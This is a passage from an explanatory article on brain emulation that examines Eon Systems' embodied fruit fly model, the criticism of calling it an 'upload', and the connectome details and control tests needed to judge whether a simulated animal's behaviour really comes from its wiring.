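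### Eon's embodied fly

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, which gave the brain model a body in March 2026. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. The system repeats four steps:

1. Something happens to the virtual fly. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust collects on the antennae. Software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
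2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and converts it into commands. The neuron oDN1 controls forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, a pair of neurons linked to the antennae starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

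Most of the output neurons in the third step are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has over 1,000 of them, and Eon used a handful. The body, called NeuroMechFly, came from another research group, which based its shape and 87 joints on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its walking controller had already been trained to imitate how flies walk.

So the wiring and the body's shape came from measurements, and training supplied the walking. Eon chose the links between brain and body by hand, including how strongly a taste drives the sensory neurons and how far a given firing rate turns the fly. The company's post says that such choices can be "somewhat arbitrarily" made. (A news report, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which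 the company's post doesn't describe.)

For vision, Eon took predicted activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, by Lappalainen and colleagues, and fed it into the matching neurons of the brain model. The post calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. In the brain model alone, neurons that detect an approaching object can activate the neurons for escape, but Eon hadn't connected escape to the body.

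### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

The argument was mostly about how Eon described this system. In the post *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026). Andregg wrote in the same post that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that Eon could not trace its motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

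Eon did not explain the 91% figure in its longer technical post, published two days later. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure for their 164 predictions. If Eon's figure came from there, it measures the brain model without a body, not how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

The main criticism was that the simulated body produces most of the behavior seen in the video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, points out that the brain model never coordinates the six legs. It sends commands like "go forward" or "turn left" to a controller that produces the walking movements. A few lines of code could replace the brain model (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. The brain model may well be doing something meaningful, but the video can't show that.

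The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and a fixed gait can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning even a badly timed signal into a normal step. It also says the glowing neurons beside the fly in the video came from the visual model, while the other brain model directed the body. Viewers would naturally have assumed this activity made the fly move.

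Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon could have tested this by running the same system with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues had done for the brain alone, but there is no such comparison in the published material. A team at the University of Washington soon showed why one was needed by training a model of a worm's nervous system to make a virtual fly's body walk.

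Some criticisms went too far. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon had the connections between cells but not their transmitters or strengths. The model includes both, but Nayebi was right that nobody had measured them in the fly. Software inferred the transmitters from images, and the strengths are synapse counts multiplied by a constant.

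Even people close to Eon disagreed with the headline. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, wrote that he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon was also more cautious in its technical post than its chief executive had been. It listed hunger, learning and hormones among the things largely missing, and said the results did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

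Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that he doesn't see uploading as "a binary concept" and that it has "different levels". He agreed that the fly wasn't a perfect replica and said much more work would be needed to reach the level people might want for themselves. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that on this view any model that uses real wiring is a partial upload, including the 2024 brain model, so the word "upload" no longer means much.

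Andregg is right that emulation can come in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on scales for the same reason. But claiming that a model has reached a certain level requires a measurement, and Eon published none for the embodied fly. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge that the company should have compared the model's behaviour with data from real flies. "Upload" also suggests a particular animal, but this system combines a female's brain wiring with a body and a visual model from other sources. Nobody had recorded how that female behaved before her brain was scanned, so the model's behaviour can't be compared with hers. It is more accurate to call Eon's fly a simplified brain model that selects among a few ready-made behaviours.

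### What the male fly map adds

One of Eon's problems was that FlyWire stops at the neck, so the model had no nerve cord to turn a command such as "go forward" into leg movements. The male fly map, finished in September 2026, includes the cord. Its brain and cord come from a single animal, as HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) explained when the early version came out. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to a Google statement quoted in Gil's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026).

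With this map, researchers can follow a signal from the eye through the brain and down to the motor neurons. A modeller could remove the pre-trained controller and let the cord's circuits produce the walking. This would be a much harder test than Eon's, because errors in the modelled brain or cord would show up as stumbling.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, called the nerve cord "a potential game changer for simulations", but wrote that getting a complete loop from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem. Programmers had flies "playing" video games within days of the September release, though most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked such a loop. Someone building a walking fly from the map will need to guess the synapse strengths and model both how muscles respond to motor neurons and how signals about leg position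 reach the cord. If they train those parts until the fly walks, their work will be open to some of the same objections as Eon's.

### Fish and mice

Zebrafish models cover particular circuits and behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that used part of the fish's wiring to predict the activity of neurons that hold the eyes steady. In others, a simulated fish with a body swims to keep up with a moving background, as real larvae do. None of these models could use the draft connectome of the whole brain, because it was not yet available when they were built.

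Work on rodents began with much bigger promises. The Blue Brain Project started in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many real cells. They had no connectome, so they packed the cell shapes into a virtual block of tissue and used rules to choose where neighbouring branches would form synapses. The model was very detailed, but it was a statistical reconstruction of typical cortex, not a copy of any one rat's circuit. The project ended in 2024 without having emulated a whole brain of any species.

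Later models of mouse cortex are larger but still rely on inferred wiring. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. The researchers based its wiring on measurements of how often different cell types connect, and adjusted the connection strengths until the activity looked realistic. In 2025 the institute and Japanese colleagues simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer, which showed that computation on that scale was possible.

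Other researchers have trained artificial neural networks on recordings from mouse visual cortex. These networks can accurately predict how real neurons will respond to videos not used in training. But their internal connections come from training rather than from the mouse's wiring, so they are simulations however accurate their predictions become.

Data is a bigger obstacle to emulating a mouse than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a point-neuron model of the whole mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest graphics processors available in 2025. This estimate doesn't account for the difficulty of passing signals between processors fast enough. Eon's two-year plan for the mouse therefore depends mainly on getting data on the brain's wiring and the properties of its neurons. By early December 2026, the company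 had not announced a working mouse model.

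## What have the attempts shown about the detail a scan must capture?

More data will bring an emulation closer only if it is the right kind. Worm modellers had a complete wiring diagram but still had to guess or tune the strengths of the connections, because for most pairs of neurons nobody had measured how one affected the other.

### What a connectome leaves out

Modellers can roughly estimate a connection's strength from its synapse count. Whether the connection excites or inhibits is harder to infer, because that depends on the receiving cell as well as the sender. SAADL, a worm neuron involved in turning, releases acetylcholine, which excites many neurons. But *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that stimulating SAADL made the sensory neuron OLLR less active. OLLR has a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by opening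 a chloride channel, which would explain the inhibition. Some neurons also send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. The worm neuron AFD can inhibit AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule).

The wiring doesn't show how quickly a connection acts or which ion channels a neuron has. Those channels determine whether the neuron fires steadily, fires in bursts or stays silent until something stimulates it. The worm's connectome includes gap junctions, but the fly connectomes used in whole-brain models don't. Neuromodulators can act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron releasing them, so the wiring doesn't show all of their targets. Plasticity rules describe how connections strengthen or weaken with experience, so a single scan of dead tissue can't reveal them. A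 scan does show the shapes of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, but Zanichelli and colleagues list them among the features whose importance is still poorly understood.

### Signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons

Randi and colleagues measured the effects between neurons that the wiring does not determine. They held 113 engineered worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes each, used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds, and used calcium imaging to record how the other neurons in the head responded. The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

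Only 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs with a direct connection reliably showed no response.

The team simulated the same experiment to see what the wiring would predict. The simulation took each connection's strength from synapse counts and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity, and let signals travel along every path through the network. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the real worms. Over all pairs, though, the simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time.

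The team then fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any new connections. The model matched the measurements better, but still poorly. Wrong strengths and signs were therefore only part of the problem, at least in a model this simple.

Another part was signalling outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of ordinary worms, though still not well. The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, but switching it on produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't contact. The shortest routes to them through the wiring depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. These responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

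A search for other such cases found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the rest, and some took less than a second. This matters for modelling because neuromodulators have a reputation for slowly adjusting how neurons respond, so a modeller might have hoped to leave them out of a short simulation.

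The experiment's engineered worms were unhealthy and crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may not be typical. Some of the simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong, but the unresponsive wired pairs and RID's effects on distant cells don't depend on the simulation. The measured effects also predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did. Modellers have begun to test their models against the measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with those from real worms.

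### A second network made of peptides

In the same year, Beets and colleagues investigated which neuropeptides can act on which receptors. *System-wide mapping of peptide-GPCR interactions in C. elegans* reports 461 matching pairs among the more than 55,384 combinations they tested.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, used these matches to map possible peptide signals. They counted two neurons as connected if one makes a peptide, the other makes a receptor that responds strongly to it, and the two run close enough together. By their more cautious estimate, 34% of all possible connections exist in this network, compared with 2.5% in the network of synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs that peptides could connect also have a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so a model based on those alone would leave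 them isolated, but peptides connect them to much of the nervous system.

This map shows which neurons could signal to each other with peptides, but not when a neuron releases a peptide, how much it releases or what the peptide does on arrival. Randi and colleagues' 53 pairs are a minimum, since their search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. The true number of important peptide connections is between 53 and a third of all pairs, and worm modellers will need many more measurements to narrow that range.

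### Predicting activity from wiring and a task

Modellers have had more success with the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They took the connections and synapse counts from connectomes, and used gene activity to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. They also assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with over a million without a connectome. The unknowns were a resting voltage and a time constant for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection.

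They found values for these numbers by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The training used no recordings of neural activity, so they could check the trained network against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction of the trained models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells are the fly's motion detectors.

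The team trained 50 versions of the network, which reached different solutions. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion. The simulated T4c cells did the same in one group of models, but they responded to downward motion in another and had no preferred direction in a third. The upward group did best on the task, with an average error of 5.297, but the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher, at 5.316. Someone choosing by performance alone could easily have picked a wrong model. A recording from a real T4c cell would rule out both wrong groups. It would also show how two of the cell types that feed into T4c respond, because the models that predicted T4c's response correctly also predicted theirs.

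The method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Researchers had good reason to think this part of the fly's brain computes motion, but they can't name a task for most regions of a mouse's brain.

### A fly model with no training

Another way to find out what the wiring explains is to test a model without training it and see what fails. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, took a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord and gave its 172,433 neurons the same settings that Shiu and colleagues had used for the brain. They wrote down what would count as success before testing 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour.

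Seven passed, including the responses to sugar and bitter tastes and the first part of the escape reflex. All seven failed when the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, so the passes depended on the real wiring. Another four passed only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's incoming synapses.

Some failures had identifiable causes. A fly jumps to escape when a neuron called the giant fibre activates the motor neuron for the jump. In the connectome, only 13 synapses join the giant fibres to these motor neurons, and in the model the signal didn't get through. In a real fly, gap junctions carry this signal. When the team added a connection by hand to stand in for them, the motor neuron fired.

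The model's sense of smell failed in a different way. In a fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model it activated 68%, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. This was partly because software had misread the transmitter of a type of neuron called APL, which normally keeps Kenyon cells quiet but excited them in the model. There are two APL cells, and silencing the one that was labelled only lowered the figure to 61%. The main cause was that one class of excitatory connection was too strong. Reducing it to 15% of the strength implied by its synapse counts gave a realistic response.

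The sugar response also hints that the borrowed settings don't transfer reliably between connectomes. Shiu and colleagues had tuned their one adjustable constant to this response in the original connectome. With the same constant in the new one, driving the sugar-sensing neurons at the original 100 spikes a second left the feeding neuron MN9 silent, and doubling the rate made MN9 fire only about two spikes a second. The connectomes come from different flies and different reconstructions, so some of this difference may be due to the reconstructions rather than the flies.

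Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body and let it search for odours behind walls. It reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for a network whose neurons had shuffled partners. Eon's fly had no such control. But fixed rules still converted motor activity into steps, and stronger activity on one side turned the body the opposite way from a real fly.

According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, a 2026 study of the fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall size of the network's response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs are routed. A model could therefore have realistic average activity and still send signals to the wrong places.

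### Different settings with the same output

Training can find settings that work but differ from the animal's. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this problem in a small circuit that controls a rhythm in the lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron that differed in their ion channels.

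The team compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasts. The rhythms of 452,516 model circuits fell within the lobsters' range on every feature. Some of these circuits had almost identical rhythms even though the synapse and channel strengths the team compared differed at least threefold.

The settings still matter, since about 98% of the combinations failed. Circuits with identical synapse strengths but different ion channels often behaved completely differently, so even a perfect measurement of every synapse would not have been enough. A later study of the circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that ion channels may be more urgent to measure than synapses. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*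 found the same ambiguity in crabs, using machine learning to search for all the combinations of 31 settings that fit the data.

Two neurons are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a scan shows that neuron A excites neuron B, and B inhibits A. A also receives an outside input I. If a and b are the neurons' steady firing rates, w is the strength of A's effect on B, and k is the strength of B's effect on A, then

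a = I − k · b

b = w · a

Substituting the first equation into the second gives b = w · I / (1 + k · w). Now suppose researchers can record only B, and find that it always fires at half the rate of the input. This tells them that w / (1 + k · w) = 1/2, or 1/w + k = 2. Infinitely many pairs of values fit. Here are two of them, with an input of 40:

| | w | k | A's rate | B's rate | B's rate with an extra input of 20 to B |
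|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Setting 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 20 | 25 |

Researchers could not learn which setting is right by varying the input to A and recording only B's steady rate, however much data they collected. They could find out by also recording A, or by stimulating B directly, as in the last column. Stimulating B makes it inhibit A more, which reduces the excitation B gets back from A, and this reduction is larger in setting 2. From the size of the rise in B's rate, they could calculate w, and then k.

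Real circuits have far more unknowns, but recording a few more neurons can help there too. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used an artificial network as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network the same connections but not the properties of the individual neurons, and trained it to match the activity of a few neurons in the first. Their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the connectome was often not enough to determine the activity, even for a network performing a specific task. But once the second network matched a few recorded neurons, it could predict the others well above chance, which it couldn't do without the connectome.

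The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the number of neurons. If that holds in real brains, it would help mouse emulation, which has to rely on sparse recordings. However, the stand-in brain was a simple network that communicated only through known connections. In a real brain, peptide signals that bypass the connectome could make the predictions much worse.

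If many settings produce the right output, any of them may be good enough for a model that only has to reproduce a rhythm under normal conditions, but such a model would be a simulation, not an emulation. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also points out that disturbing circuits that seem identical can expose differences between them. A drug or an injury might do the same.

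The ambiguity also makes it risky to combine data from many animals. Each animal's settings may work only together, so the average of several working circuits might not work. Averaging the two settings in the table gives a B rate of 20.9 instead of 20. That error is small, but it might not stay small in a circuit with thousands of settings.

### Removing one detail at a time

Zanichelli and colleagues call their plan for small animals a "detail-first" strategy because it is meant to show which details a faithful emulation needs. Researchers could build the most complete model they can of one animal and set aside some of its recordings for testing. They would then remove one kind of detail, such as all gap junctions, refit the remaining settings, and measure how much the model's error on those recordings grows. If the increase is small compared with the animal's own trial-to-trial variation,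 later scans may not need that detail.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested how well their visual model worked with less detail. When they kept the wiring but set the neurons' properties and synapse strengths at random, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark but did badly on the direction of motion. A trained model that had the connections between individual neurons but not the synapse counts could predict which cells detect motion but not which direction they prefer. Merging the four subtypes of T4 and of T5 cells into one type each did not make the predictions worse. Merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as those of the model with random settings.

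How much detail a model needs therefore depends on what it has to predict. The poor result with merged cell types is also a reason to be cautious about whole-fly models that give every neuron the same properties.

Refitting is necessary for a fair comparison, but it can hide a missing detail. If researchers delete the peptides from a worm model, for example, the fitting procedure may strengthen some synapses to compensate. The model could then match ordinary recordings despite lacking the peptides, so the held-out tests should include perturbation tests. In support of this approach, *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found that models of mouse cortex with added biological constraints predicted the effects of disturbing neurons with light better than standard networks did.

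In flies, researchers could use the connectome to decide which perturbations to try. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes combining this wiring map with stimulation experiments to estimate the causal effect of one neuron on another. The method is meant to work even when unrecorded neurons influence both.

Removing details one at a time can also miss those that substitute for each other. Minnick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they silenced groups of excitatory neurons in their overactive smell circuit. From the effects of silencing the three largest groups separately, they expected 46% of the Kenyon cells to remain active when they silenced all three, but only 25% did. With eight kinds of detail, there are 28 possible pairs to remove and 256 possible models in all. Refitting them all is manageable for a worm but would take a great deal of computation for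 a mouse.

Researchers can sometimes remove a detail from the animal as well, as they did with the mutant worms. If the wiring-based simulation's only fault were its missing peptides, it should have matched the mutants well. It didn't, so it must have had other faults too.

### Would the answer hold in another species?

Researchers could use the results from one species to predict those in the next. After ranking the details by importance in the worm, they would write down the ranking they expect in the fish or fly before removing the same details there. If the rankings differ, they should find out why before using either as a guide to the mouse.

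Because many worm neurons don't spike, worm experiments may understate the importance in mammals of the ion channels that shape spikes. They may also overstate the importance of peptides. Randi and colleagues note that signalling by diffusion may suit such a small animal especially well, and that distance could make it slower or weaker in a mammal. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most, if not all, neurons in mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them, so the mouse's larger size alone isn't a good reason to leave peptides out of a model of its brain.

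Results from flies could also be misleading because fly wiring is similar from one individual to another, and the visual system repeats almost the same circuit across the eye. This allowed Lappalainen and colleagues to give every neuron of a type the same settings. Mouse cortex depends more on learning, so two neurons of the same type may have quite different connections. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* measured activity and wiring in the same neurons to test whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Such a rule can help fill in a typical circuit, but it can't supply the strength of a particular synapse in a particular mouse.

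Closely related species probably pose less of a problem. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compared the possible peptide connections of three related worms and found that 2% to 8% of each species' connections were unique to it. No one has made such a comparison between fly and mouse, which are much more distantly related, but researchers could start one with the MICrONS data from mouse cortex.

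### What scans can show and what the evidence supports

| Detail | Can a scan show it? | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse strength | Roughly, from synapse counts | Minnick and colleagues had to cut one class of connection to 15% of its counted strength to get a realistic response to odours. |
| Synapse sign | Partly. Software can infer the transmitter from images, but the effect also depends on the receptor. | Lappalainen and colleagues could predict which cells prefer light or dark as long as they had the signs. |
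| Delays and speed | Mostly not | In Prinz and colleagues' model, neurons fired in the wrong order when slow synapses were strong where fast ones should have been. |
| Ion channels | Not with standard electron microscopy. Protein labels may show some. | Prinz and colleagues got very different rhythms from circuits with identical synapses. |
| Gap junctions | Yes in the worm, but current fly connectomes lack them | The escape signal in Minnick and colleagues' model reached the jump motor neuron only after they added a substitute. |
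| Neuromodulators | Not from wiring. Gene activity or protein labels can show which signals are possible. | Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of worm neurons that probably communicate only outside synapses. |
| Plasticity rules | No. They require experiments on living animals. | Minnick and colleagues' virtual fly learned to avoid an odour when they added a rule for weakening synapses. |
| Glia | Their shapes, but not their effects | Unclear. None of the experiments described here tested a model with and without them. |

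## What does it prove if an emulation behaves like the animal?

Lifelike behaviour is evidence for an emulation's brain model only if the brain model produced it. The other parts of a virtual fly can produce surprisingly convincing behaviour with little help from the brain model. So even if a virtual fly walks, feeds, grooms and escapes like a real one, its behaviour alone doesn't show that its builders can ignore details such as ion channels.

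### Scoring what an animal does

Automated tracking can detect differences that people would miss. *High-throughput behavioural phenotyping of 25 C. elegans disease models including patient-specific mutations* (O’Brien, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) compared normal worms with 25 strains, each with a mutation in a different gene, and found differences in all 25. The team filmed the worms for five minutes undisturbed, six minutes with flashes of blue light, which worms try to escape, and five minutes of recovery. Software reduced the recordings to 8,289 measurements of shape, posture and movement.

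An emulated worm in a simulated body could take the same test. Its score would need careful interpretation because many of the measurements overlap. A worm that was slightly too slow but otherwise perfect would fail hundreds of them.

Flies have more behaviours that researchers can score. *Autobehaver*, a paper on automated fly tracking, lists existing tests of climbing, grooming, aggression, take-off, gait, sleep and courtship. In *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies*, Berman, Choi and colleagues (2014) used software to find the categories instead, but the behaviours it distinguished filled only about half of the flies' time, so a test based on named behaviours would ignore the other half.

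*Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) tracked eight points on a mouse's body and divided its movement into 25 "syllables", such as rearing, grooming and walking, which typically lasted about 400 milliseconds. Three other programs divided the same recordings into pieces of 33 to 100 milliseconds. An emulated mouse could therefore do well with one program and badly with another, so researchers should choose the program before they see the results. They also need to know how much real mice differ from each other, because the emulation has failed if software can tell it from real mice more easily than it can tell two groups of real mice apart.

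### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A model can pass a behavioral test for the wrong reasons. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed this by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly.

The worm model had all 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on each neuron's transmitter. The fly body had 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its legs and body. The team fed the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The team trained the decoder by trial and error until the legs followed movements recorded from real walking flies. They did not train the worm network or its sensory connections.

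The resulting "digital sphinx" walks realistically, with the joint angles and leg coordination of a fly, though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can match an animal's behaviour without matching its biology, and called their own model "scientifically meaningless". In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the decoder is a readout G so flexible that it can make up for a completely wrong rule F.

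The team also wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning happened in the decoder. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory agreed, telling The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for training to map their activity onto leg movements. The claim is plausible, but the team did not test it.

The journal eLife published the preprint *The digital sphinx* with its reviews in August 2026. In its assessment, eLife rated the finding "valuable" and the evidence "solid", but also asked for more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods and a discussion of the deeper difficulties of modelling brains. One reviewer wanted the team to run the missing controls by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple dynamical system.

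Two reviewers questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so their circuits might have supplied a genuine rhythm that the decoder turned into steps. One of them suspected that the trick would be harder with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if they had not built it to be useless. If they had used a fly connectome and connected the senses correctly, the walking might have looked just as good, and the team could not have told from the video whether the connectome mattered.

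### Which part produces the behaviour?

The behaviour of a virtual animal can come from the brain model, the body model or the interface between them. Eon's fly got its steps from a walking controller in the body, and the sphinx got them from its decoder. To find out where a behaviour comes from, researchers have to change one part and run the model again.

Researchers can start by shuffling the connectome. If the behaviour survives, it didn't depend on the exact wiring, but if it disappears, the conclusion depends on how much the shuffle destroyed. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) found that a network based on a connectome seemed to beat a random one. The advantage almost vanished when the comparison network kept each neuron's number of connections and both networks started training from the same kind of random values.

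*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) shuffled the connections in two connectomes in several ways. One connectome came from a female fly and one from a male, and each covers the brain and nerve cord. Sugar no longer activated the feeding neuron MN9 after connections were shuffled across the whole nervous system. But when neurons only swapped partners with others of the same type, MN9 fired about as fast as before or faster. Normal feeding would therefore be evidence that a model connects the right types of neuron, but not that it connects the right individual neurons.

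Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, showed that it also matters which behaviour is tested. They modelled the leg circuits of two male flies without a body or any trained parts. Rhythm was easy to produce, and 19 of 40 rewired versions of one fly's circuits could produce a stronger rhythm than the real wiring. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles take turns. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation and −1 means the muscles always act together, it scored 0.31, and the best rewired version scored 0.15. The other fly's real wiring scored 0.17, and its rewired versions scored at most 0.08. This supports the reviewers' worry about the sphinx, because a stepping rhythm is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring.

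Shuffling can also give a misleading result if the interface is trained. A decoder trained on one network will probably fail with another simply because it learned to read the first network's signals, so researchers need to retrain it for each substitute to make the comparison fair. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave each of their networks the same training. The fly could walk with any of them, but it walked more accurately with the connectome. When walking straight at 3 centimetres a second, it had an average angle error of 5.6 degrees with the connectome, 7.8 with a rewired version and 7.2 with an ordinary artificial network.

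Jin's team also treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu's and Guan's teams treated it as inhibitory. Jin's controller still walked well, so good walking after training can't show which assumption is right.

Another control is to replace the brain's contribution with a simple rule or a constant. Minnick and colleagues' odour-tracking fly had convincingly passed a shuffling test, but a hand-written rule calculated its turns by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network mainly contributed a single number to this rule, the valence, which measures how attractive the odour is.

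Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources on average, fewer than the original's 30.25 but still far more than a shuffled network. With the odour rule switched off, the rebuilt fly reached only 1.9, the same as a random walk. It needed the real wiring to produce a high valence, but not to steer. With the rule on and the valence fixed at 1, the real network reached 23.5 sources, a shuffled one reached 22.9, and one with its odour-learning centre disabled reached 24.8.

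Minnick and colleagues had run a similar test and acknowledged that their results didn't show that the connectome computed the turn. They also replayed the fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position with its senses disconnected. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% with its senses working, so its success depended on sensory feedback rather than a lucky path.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by basing the interface on anatomy and freezing it before testing. Muñoz Arias fixed the links between motor neurons and joints, then replaced the simulated muscles with motors and springs. A reflex that resists a push on the leg persisted in 39 of 40 set-ups, which is good evidence that it comes from the wiring and not from a particular kind of muscle. Neither connectome produced coordinated six-legged walking, and the model flies could not hold themselves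 upright without an added controller.

### New situations, perturbations and long runs

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a real upload should respond to new situations as the original fly would, and keep doing so indefinitely. New situations can expose a model that has only learned to copy the movements in its training data. Researchers could stop adjusting the model, then tilt the floor, add weight to one leg or put an obstacle in the way, and film real flies under the same conditions. If the model responds as the real flies do, it is doing more than replaying movements from its training data. It could still be a well-trained controller that works nothing like a fly's brain, because a good controller can also adapt to a slope.

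Perturbation tests are better at exposing that kind of controller, because they require the model's neurons to correspond to the animal's. The sphinx, for example, has no fly neurons to silence. In the fly built by Minnick and colleagues, activating the steering neuron DNa01 on either side turned the body towards that side, as in real flies, even with every hand-written turning rule switched off. The rewired versions turned left whichever side was activated. But activating both DNa02 neurons made the model speed up, whereas real flies slow down, and activating the giant fibre, which should trigger an escape, had no effect. The model had still found almost every odour source despite these errors.

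Perturbing the whole animal can reveal hidden differences too. One of the mutant strains O'Brien and colleagues studied behaved almost normally until they exposed it to a chemical that made the mutation's effects easier to see. An emulation could have a similar hidden fault. Zanichelli and colleagues list Randi and colleagues' measurements among the available perturbation data for worms. The builders of a worm emulation could test it against these measurements, provided they haven't already used them to tune it.

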